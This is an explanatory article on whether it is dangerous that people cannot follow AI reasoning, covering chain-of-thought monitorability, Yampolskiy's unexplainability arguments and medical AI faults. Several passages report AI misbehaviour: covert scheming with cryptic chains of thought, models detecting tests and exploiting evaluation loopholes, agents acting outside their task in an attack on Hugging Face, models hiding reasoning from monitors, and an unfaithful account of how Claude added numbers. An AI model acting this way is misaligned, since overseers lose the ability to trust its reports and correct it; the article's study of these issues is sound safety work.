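# Is It Dangerous That Humans Cannot Follow AI Reasoning?

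## What does it mean that humans cannot follow an AI's reasoning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write essays, score loan applications, propose proofs and operate computers. For many of these tasks, not even the engineers who built the system can fully explain how it got from its input to its output. Some researchers consider this a safety problem, while others consider it a common feature of useful technology that is tolerable as long as somebody checks the results. However, "cannot follow" covers several different situations, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

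### From input to output

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do arithmetic in layers of small units called neurons, named for their loose resemblance to brain cells. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum on after a simple adjustment. If a neuron receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. A common adjustment turns negative sums into zero, so this neuron passes on 0. This calculation is easy to follow, but a large model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow at once.

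A language model is the kind of network behind chatbots. Software first cuts the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through the network's layers in order, and the last layer scores every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one of the higher-scoring pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All this arithmetic is the model's internal computation. The output is what the system delivers, such as an answer, a score, a proof or an action.

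Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that during training, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights of a network's connections whenever the network makes a mistake on the examples. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges, and deeper layers combine simple features into faces or objects. Engineers choose the data and the training method but not the features, which come without labels.

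Developers train a reasoning model to write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Ronacher, a software developer writing in August 2026, points out that this is ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad as part of its response. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of a chain of thought with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then fitted the answer to the riddle line by line, explaining, for example, that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system first wrote out what each line might mean, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

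An explanation is anything that a person receives as the reason for an output. A post-hoc explanation is one that the system or somebody else produces after the output to account for it. The line-by-line defence of the sugar cube was a post-hoc explanation that was easy to read but supported a wrong answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why writing out its reasoning helps a model. In a transformer, the usual design, information within one run moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that appears in a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as text and then takes that text in again. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. Designs with recurrent depth, which run the same layers several times before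 writing the next piece of text, loosen this limit. The paper adds that people can by default understand what these models write in the chain of thought, but that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear there.

People also dispute whether any of this should be called "reasoning." Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a critique by Apple researchers with the gold medals that such models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Apple researchers wrote of an "illusion of thinking" and found that accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions.

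### Four cases

Sometimes people do not understand the output itself. Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, and his colleagues used deep learning to design wireless chips, and published the work in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the software took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks. The user, the chip expert and the developer of the software cannot say why a layout works, but they can measure whether it does. The designers claim that the chips outperform conventional ones, and Princeton University (2025) repeats this claim. Another laboratory could test it without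 understanding the layouts.

A chain of thought can also be unreadable. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research with OpenAI, examined models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Decoder, a news site, describes the odd vocabulary in the chains of thought. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, which a patient reader could learn, but "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted in meaning, and phrases such as "disclaim illusions" stayed cryptic. The model's developers had the full text but were no better placed than an outsider to interpret such phrases.

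Legibility is the technical term for how easily a reader can follow a text, whether or not the text reflects the model's internal computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the user's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused or mistaken chain of thought can still get the top score, because the scale measures only whether a person can follow it. Five reasoning models scored between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the maximum on hard benchmark questions, so unreadable text was the exception among them. These scores may be too high, because another AI model assigned them and only chains that led to correct answers counted. Legibility also depends on the reader. For example, DeepSeek-R1, one of the five models, occasionally switched into Chinese, which only users who read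 Chinese could follow.

Nobody can fully trace a model's internal computation, even when the output is as simple as the name of a capital city. That includes users, domain experts and even the developers, who can inspect every number in it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model, Claude, performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and that the strategies in them "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability is the field that tries to describe a model's internal computation in terms people understand. With their methods of March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers needed a few hours to make sense of a fraction of the computation on a prompt of a few dozen words.

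The remaining case is the hardest to notice, because readers believe they have followed the reasoning. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation is legible and the method is correct, but it is not the method the network had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do sums separately.

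That explanation lacked faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the output. A user cannot notice the mismatch, and a mathematician would find no error to correct. Only someone with access to the internal computation and the tools to examine it can see the mismatch, and then only for simple tasks. Emmons and colleagues say this is why they don't measure faithfulness at all, since measuring it directly would require interpreting the entire internal computation as a process of reasoning.

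### Who cannot follow, and why

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), written well before chatbots were common, discusses spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret. The person affected may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the opacity may arise from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they run, in which case neither disclosure nor training is enough.

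Some AI reasoning is unreadable to users because the company that made the model withholds it. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI states that it shows users only a summary of the reasoning text of models such as o3, and gives safety as the reason. When it introduced this policy in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that it did not want rivals to train their own models on the text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone who runs gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for download, can read its raw chain of thought. Users of the hosted models cannot do the same because of a business decision, and that restriction does not apply to OpenAI's own staff.

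Lack of skill is a more familiar obstacle. A borrower may not understand a credit formula, but can hire a statistician who does. Anthropic's researchers have no such expert to hire when the scale of their own model keeps them from following its computation. A claim that "humans" cannot follow a system is more useful if it specifies which humans, because hidden text, missing skill and untraceable computation call for different remedies.

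### Understanding is not the same as checking

Much of the disagreement about AI opacity comes from conflating understanding, verification, prediction and reliability. People understand a model when they know how it produces its outputs. They verify an output when they establish that it is correct, whether or not they know how the model reached it. They predict an output when they say in advance what the model will produce for a given input. Reliability, unlike the other three, is a property of the model, and means that the model is right often enough on the cases people use it for.

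Suppose a bank forecasts whether applicants will repay a loan using a short formula that divides income by debts and multiplies the result by an economic index, which a supplier recalculates every night. The formula's designer understands it completely, but she cannot predict tomorrow's scores because she does not have tomorrow's index. She also cannot verify a forecast until the borrower repays or defaults, and the formula may predict repayment poorly.

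If a neural network replaces the formula, a clerk may notice that it rejects everyone who has changed jobs within the year and accepts everyone else. He can then predict its decisions, but he does not know how the network arrives at them. He also never learns what became of the applicants, so the model may be a bad one without his knowing. An auditor checks a single loan for which the network forecast a default and sees that the borrower stopped paying in the eighth month. She has verified that one forecast, but she does not know how the network reached it, what it will forecast for the next applicant, or how often it is wrong.

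The bank might also own a network that is right about 95 applicants in 100, but no loan has yet fallen due. Nobody at the bank understands the network, can predict its outputs or has verified a single forecast. The network is reliable, but the manager has no evidence of that, so he cannot responsibly act on its forecasts. He needs a track record of many verified outputs, which he can collect without learning how the network works. That record is evidence about applicants like the ones in it, so if the bank opens in a new country, he will again lack some of the evidence he needs.

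### The dispute

Those who see a danger argue that checking outputs comes too late or catches too little. Korbak and colleagues trace many of the potential risks of advanced AI agents (systems that act toward goals with limited supervision) to their opacity. They value readable chains of thought because an overseer can search them for an intent to misbehave. If that text becomes unreadable or stops reflecting what the model does, the overseer loses a warning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people will be unable to understand some accurate explanations.

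Their opponents hold that people have always relied on things they do not understand, and have done so safely when someone tested those things and kept a record. On this view, the record of repaid loans is what protects the bank. They also suspect that much of the apparent depth of AI reasoning comes from how it is presented. Ronacher complains that the industry has made reasoning traces "sound special and exotic", and a long technical text can impress a reader even if no difficult reasoning produced it.

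The two sides disagree about three matters of fact. One is whether the part of the reasoning that people cannot follow affects the answer. A cryptic phrase in a chain of thought may be a step the answer depends on, or it may be padding. Researchers can test this by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes, as Korbak and colleagues recommend.

Another question is whether ignorance of that part changes what happens. A bank that cannot explain its network may grant the same loans and suffer the same losses as a bank that can, in which case its ignorance costs it nothing. But if an explanation would have revealed that the network was rejecting solvent applicants because of a fault in the data, the bank lost money by not having one.

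The last question is whether people defer to what they cannot follow for bad reasons. Accepting AI advice when it is wrong is called overreliance, and Bengio and colleagues describe users who trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident. It would help if users could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, an ability called discrimination. Trusting the system less is not enough. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who accepts them all accepts 20 errors. A user who rejects 20 answers at random will, on average, still accept 16 errors and also reject 16 correct answers. A person can lose discrimination without becoming any more or less trusting overall.

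## What are the main arguments that it is, or is not, a danger?

Yampolskiy's argument goes furthest, because he thinks no future research will let people fully understand every decision of a very capable AI. Others worry more narrowly about how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. "Unexplainability" means that for certain decisions nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, because an accurate one would be too large. "Incomprehensibility" means that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation, because human understanding is limited. Neither claim applies to simple systems, such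 as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

He starts from the premise that a complete explanation is as complex as the model. Suppose a network uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or reject her. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's weights would be accurate, but it would just copy the network, and nobody would learn anything from it. An explanation that cites the two most important facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

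Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. A computer can store any decision, together with the model and the data behind it, as a string of zeros and ones. There are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter ones (four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string), so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true at any length, because there are 2^N strings of N digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. If an explanation has to be a shorter version of the model that loses no information, some models have no explanation.

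The counting is correct, but it only shows that some strings have no shorter version, and a bank's network may not be one of them. Training leaves patterns in a network's weights, so they are not a random string. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. If the network rejects everyone without an income, whatever the other 99 facts are, then "You have no income" is an accurate and sufficient reason for one rejection, even though the applicant learns almost nothing from it about how the network treats other people. That rule is short, though it may be hard to establish that it has no exceptions.

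Yampolskiy's own chess example contradicts his conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. A program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is completely accurate, and a good player can follow it. It proves that the move is right but doesn't describe how the program found it. Yampolskiy uses "explanation" both for a proof that an output is correct and for an account of the internal computation, but the compression argument applies only to the latter. His conclusion also goes well beyond his definitions, which concern only "certain decisions".

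A developer could also build an AI that makes only decisions that can be explained briefly. Yampolskiy advises against this because such an AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so could itself be unsafe. But a bank might reasonably accept worse forecasts in return for reasons it can examine, depending on how much worse the forecasts are.

His remaining premise is that some complete explanations are too complex for people to understand. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Nobody has scored above 250 on an IQ test, so he expects that no one could understand an idea that requires a higher score. He also notes that one could rewrite any network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand.

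The tree is the most convincing of these examples, since nobody can keep billions of branches in mind. The IQ figure is weaker because IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult an idea is. People also get past the limits of memory by writing things down and dividing the work among specialists. Still, it is plausible that some complete explanations would be too complex for any team of people to understand.

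### What Charlesworth's theorem shows

Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems about the limits of proof, such as Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. He matches AI decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, but admits that this matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. He therefore doesn't identify any actual decision, such as one about a loan, that lacks an explanation.

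His other support is the Comprehensibility Theorem. Charlesworth first published it in a logic journal, then presented it to AI researchers in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It concerns halting problems. A halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, and it can be very hard even for a short program. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

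Suppose a piece of software tries to answer halting problems, and an agent, which can be a person, a team or a machine, can always work out and prove what the software will answer and whether that answer is wrong. Charlesworth proves, roughly, that the agent can then also prove that the software fails on some halting problem that the agent solves.

The idea behind the proof is to build a program, here called Contrary, that runs S to predict whether Contrary will stop and then does the opposite of S's prediction. If S never gives an answer, Contrary waits for ever. So S either gives a wrong answer about Contrary or gives none. A can prove which of these happens, and so work out what Contrary does. Charlesworth warns that this informal version relies on a loose kind of self-reference that can produce paradoxes, and he replaces it with a formal proof.

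Now suppose that S is an exact simulation of A. A cannot prove that S lacks A's ability, because S has it, so A cannot prove everything the theorem requires about its own simulation. Charlesworth needs an extra assumption to turn this into a limit on self-understanding. He calls it Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. According to the thesis, fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. Yampolskiy quotes Charlesworth's conclusion without the assumption and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

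That inference is much stronger than the theorem. Charlesworth requires proofs about infinitely many halting problems, and he says his result apparently restricts only an agent's *deductive* understanding of itself. A person who cannot prove every fact about her own brain can still explain why she took an umbrella. The theorem also implies that if software correctly answers every halting problem that people can settle by proof, then people cannot prove all the required facts about that software. This is closer to Yampolskiy's subject than self-knowledge is, but it rules out only an exhaustive set of proofs, which a bank doesn't need to find out why its network rejected an applicant. Yampolskiy's main arguments don't depend on the theorem, and he leaves it out of a shorter version, Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*.

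A related result gives people an advantage over an AI system. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if its users assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provable solution. Their proof uses a program built so that the system would contradict itself by certifying that the program always stops. An accurate system therefore never certifies the program, but people who assume the system is accurate can use that assumption to prove that the program always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan add that looser definitions may avoid the conflict and still be useful in practice.

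### Do people need the whole explanation?

One objection to Yampolskiy is that hardly anybody needs a complete explanation. A rejected borrower wants to know what she could change, and a regulator wants to know whether her postcode counted against her. The bank can check the postcode without understanding the whole network, by changing it, leaving the other 99 facts alone and running the network again. If the decision changes, the postcode made a difference in her case.

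The reply is that nobody knows in advance which parts are relevant. The bank tested the postcode because somebody suspected it. If the fault lies in how the network combines job title with the hour of the application, nobody may think to test for it. The bank could have a computer test all 4,950 pairs of the 100 facts, but there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes a fault in language models called misattributed grounding, in which a model uses evidence from the wrong part of a long text. Standard measures of faithfulness miss the resulting errors, so an auditor who relied on those measures would approve the answers.

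The reply shows that a partial explanation can leave out something important, but not that people need a complete one, because auditors can search widely and put most of their effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Yampolskiy fears that if all we have is a black box (a system whose inner workings nobody can follow), we won't be able to understand the causes of failures. That is too pessimistic, since investigators can often rerun a failed case, changing one detail at a time. But they can do this only after the failure, which is too late for some uses.

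### What happens in untested conditions?

The argument from untested conditions is based on the fact that tests cover only a small share of the situations in which people will use a model. The model's good behaviour in those tests may depend on something that is absent elsewhere. To predict how it will behave elsewhere, people would need to know why it behaved well in the tests, though they would not need to understand it completely. At present they do not know why.

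Tests do cover only a small share of possible cases. If each of the 100 facts in the mortgage example were a yes-or-no question, there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible applicants, far more than any bank could test. Language models have a much wider range of uses. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult.

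Low coverage is not necessarily a problem, however. Suppose a bank tests its network on 3,000 randomly chosen applicants and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the bank would get this result only about 5 per cent of the time. It therefore has good evidence that the rate is lower, without knowing anything about how the network works. But to show in the same way that errors occur less than once in a million cases, the bank would need about three million tests without an error. The evidence also applies only if future applicants resemble those in the sample.

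Language models often fail to meet that condition. Bengio and colleagues describe their abilities as "jagged". A model can answer expert-level mathematics questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture, so a tester cannot assume that a model that succeeds at a harder task will manage an easier one. They also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, passing even a very large number of tests does not show how it will behave in real use.

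A model can also change after its tests. *From Interpretability to Control* reports a 2026 proof that a model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) after a single harmless-looking change to its weights. Two models that behave identically in every test can therefore react differently to further training. The proof does not establish how often such changes happen. A developer can protect against part of the risk by repeating the tests after each update, but only for the situations the tests cover.

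Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that the fundamental challenge in AI safety is generalisation, meaning how a model carries over what it learned in training to new situations. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," he writes, and he thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Newer models work in environments that differ more and more from their training, and they often deal with other AI systems that are also changing.

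Pachocki's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. OpenAI had no theory that could have predicted which good habits would carry over to the new situation.

Pachocki traces the problem to the two main ways of training a model to behave well. In the first, another AI usually judges the model's actions against a written set of principles, and the developer rewards the model accordingly. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the second, developers build on examples of good behaviour in the text the model first learned from. Further training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model can learn to distort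 its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. In both cases, the model may behave well in a test for reasons that do not last.

The weakest step is the claim that people must know why a model behaves well before they can predict what it will do. The clerk who spotted the network's rule about job changes could predict its decisions without understanding the network. His rule might fail for a kind of applicant he had never seen, but an explanation of the network might fail there too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, finds that current methods also have difficulty generalising when conditions change and are hard to apply to the largest models. The review leaves open whether researchers could do the same safety work equally well without these methods.

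*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that understanding how an AI system works could provide evidence that it will stay safe in new situations, but leaves open whether the research will mature enough to support verification. Some developers already use interpretability to supplement their safety tests. It is still unclear how often the newer interpretability techniques outperform simple methods, including those that use only inputs and outputs.

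OpenAI has no theory, so it relies mainly on observation. Pachocki calls monitoring the chain of thought the company's "primary bet". If developers reward only the final result and leave the chain of thought alone, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how fast the decline is. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum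 speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

An unpredictable model is not necessarily dangerous. A bank that opens in a new country can run its network alongside human loan officers for a year and compare the results before letting the network make any decisions. The bank still does not know how the network works, but it avoids most of the possible losses. This method suits a network with one narrow task, but it is much harder to apply to an agent that people use for thousands of different tasks and that can cause serious harm the first time it misjudges a new situation.

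### The deflationary argument

One can argue that AI reasoning is never dangerous merely because humans cannot follow it. On this view, an output matters only if someone acts on it, and a person who cannot follow the reasoning behind it either checks it in another way or defers to it. If she checks it, not understanding the reasoning does no harm. If she defers, the fault is hers, and she can correct it.

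Much of ordinary life fits this description. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. Engineers can measure the performance of Princeton's odd-looking chips. But the argument leaves out the option of ignoring the output. The bank manager should do that if he has no track record to go on. His ignorance then loses him whatever the correct forecasts would have been worth, but this is a missed benefit rather than a danger.

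The argument holds only if a human always stands between an output and its effect, some other check exists, and people can correct their tendency to defer to AI.

The need for a human in between is the easiest premise to challenge. Pachocki describes models that operate computers and work with one another. When an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, its output is the action, so no reader can check it or defer to it first. A defender of the argument could answer that whoever gave the agent access should have done the checking. But that person would have had to judge how the agent would behave in situations that had not yet arisen, which is the problem of untested conditions again. Without that knowledge, giving the agent access is safe only if the access is limited enough that its worst mistake would be tolerable.

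Whether people can check an AI's answer another way depends on the task. A chess player can play through the 12 moves, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. For a loan, the only conclusive check is whether the borrower repays, which may take years to find out. Checking can also take as long as doing the work. A lawyer who must read 400 cases to confirm an AI's summary of them saves no time by using it.

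Even a good check becomes less reliable when developers train a model to pass it. Suppose a set of tests catches 90 per cent of the errors that human programmers make, and a developer trains a model until its programs pass them all. Any remaining errors are ones that the tests miss, so the 90 per cent figure no longer applies. Pachocki says that current training generally improves abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. The loopholes that Bengio and colleagues describe count against the claim that checking makes ignorance of an AI's reasoning harmless, because a check protects people only against the errors it can detect.

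The premise about deference rests on the assumption that deferring is a mistake. Suppose an AI system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and its user, working alone, would answer 80 correctly. If she cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, her best policy is to accept them all, including the five errors. It would be unfair to blame her for this, and she could improve her results only by getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

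Yampolskiy fears that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations will not notice if an AI starts to give wrong or manipulative answers. He adds that an advanced AI could tailor false explanations to a particular person's weaknesses. This would be a serious problem for someone with no other evidence. A bank that regularly compares forecasts with repayments could notice a rise in errors without reading any explanation, though perhaps late. But a patient or a first-time investor often has no such record and knows too little to judge the answer itself. For them, the deflationary argument holds only if training, warnings or a different presentation would help them recognise wrong answers, and only experiments can show whether they would.

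## Does it matter for decisions that nobody can follow a model's internal computation?

Medicine is a good place to test these arguments, because doctors have long used treatments they cannot explain, and hospitals record what happens to their patients. Some of the best-documented faults in AI systems also come from medicine.

### The case for relying on results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better was enough for doctors to prescribe both drugs.

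Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. The investigators stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

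Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a hospital can choose between a network that finds 950 of every 1,000 tumours and a simpler model that finds 900 but that its doctors can follow. The simpler model would miss 50 more tumours, so choosing it would be justified only if being able to follow it prevented at least as much harm in some other way. The alternative to the network may also be a doctor who cannot fully explain her own judgement. London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, despite robust evidence that these methods often do better.

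A related argument is that people want to understand a model mainly so they can catch its errors, make sure it treats patients fairly, or hold somebody responsible for it. If a hospital can do these things by testing the model, it loses little by not understanding how the model works.

Both arguments rest on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A parent who reads 39°C on a thermometer is justified in believing that her child has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works. But the same thermometer may be useless in an oven, and a network that is reliable in one hospital may be unreliable in another.

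*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should test and certify the performance of AI systems instead of explaining their outputs afterwards. It distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which means depending on a system because its results are consistent and people can verify them. It is a position paper, so it doesn't show that certification would catch the faults that matter. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is just as critical of post-hoc explanations but recommends using models that people can follow from the start.

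### How a model differs from a drug

The comparison with medicines has a weakness. A drug trial tests a stable substance in a defined group of patients. Aspirin is the same molecule wherever a patient buys it, but a neural network that reads X-rays might work differently when the hospital buys a new scanner, and its developer may also retrain it.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in drug trials, so doctors have to judge whether a drug will still help someone with three other illnesses. Regulators could also treat models more like drugs by approving each one for specific uses, requiring tests in several hospitals, and repeating those tests as conditions change. That would answer the objection if the tests found the dangerous faults.

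Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working reliably in new settings or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make such teams more accurate, which experiments on clinicians could test. The history of medical AI provides more evidence about whether models work reliably in new settings.

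### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains why the project's most accurate models, neural networks, were never used on patients.

On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that they gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about a patient, had an AUC of 0.77.

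The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

Suppose 20 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, 5 in 100 die in intensive care, and the death rate for all pneumonia patients is 11 in 100. A model that learns from hospital records will give the patients with asthma a low risk score. If a hospital sends them home because of this score, 15 more in every 100 will die.

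The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have similar faults they did not know about. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, in which a person could change the weight for asthma.

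So inspection did change a decision, but the researchers inspected a different model instead of the networks and inferred from it what the networks had probably learned. An ordinary accuracy test would not have warned them, because the asthma patients in the test records had also been in intensive care, so a low score for them would have counted as correct.

The researchers could have found the fault without opening the network, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, just as the bank could change an applicant's postcode. Each record in one of the project's data sets contained only 46 facts, so a computer could have tried changing each one. But somebody would still have had to recognise that a lower score for asthma was dangerous, which requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, not how networks work.

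One can also argue that the model made no mistake. It correctly estimated how likely patients were to die if they received the usual care. That estimate is useful for finding patients who need more care, but it was the wrong one for deciding who could do without hospital care. On this view, the lesson is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model adds up contributions from each fact and from a few pairs of facts, and a graph or chart shows how much each one raises or lowers the risk. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these patients by about 0.02, so the readable model nearly matched them. This supports the advice to use readable models, at least for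 records with a few dozen clearly labelled facts. The result may not extend to X-rays, which have thousands of pixels that mean little individually.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients sought or received care sooner. The graph for heart rate looked strange because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a normal or unmeasured rate.

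*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, adds that the rules from the 1990s contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease. The speaker believes that the neural network had also learned those patterns. If so, the researchers were right to suspect further faults, but reading the rules had not been enough to find them.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

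A shortcut is a feature that helps a model get the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the problem people want it to solve. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one by testing models on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

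Pneumonia was far more common at one training hospital than the other. It appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so anyone who knew where an image came from could make a good guess. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two hospitals. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on one hospital at a time, which made this clue useless, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

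To confirm that the clue mattered, they then trained networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

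Zech and colleagues also used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left and right. But the tokens were not the only clue, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. The researchers found another clue by looking through the images themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and the hospital stored those images with inverted colours.

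None of this required anyone to follow the network's nearly seven million weights. A hospital in Indiana would have had good reason to distrust the figure of 0.931 even without knowing why the model did worse there. Knowing the reason is more useful to the developer, who has to decide whether to remove the tokens or collect images from more hospitals. The Indiana result is imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The study also found no significant drop in two of its five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals.

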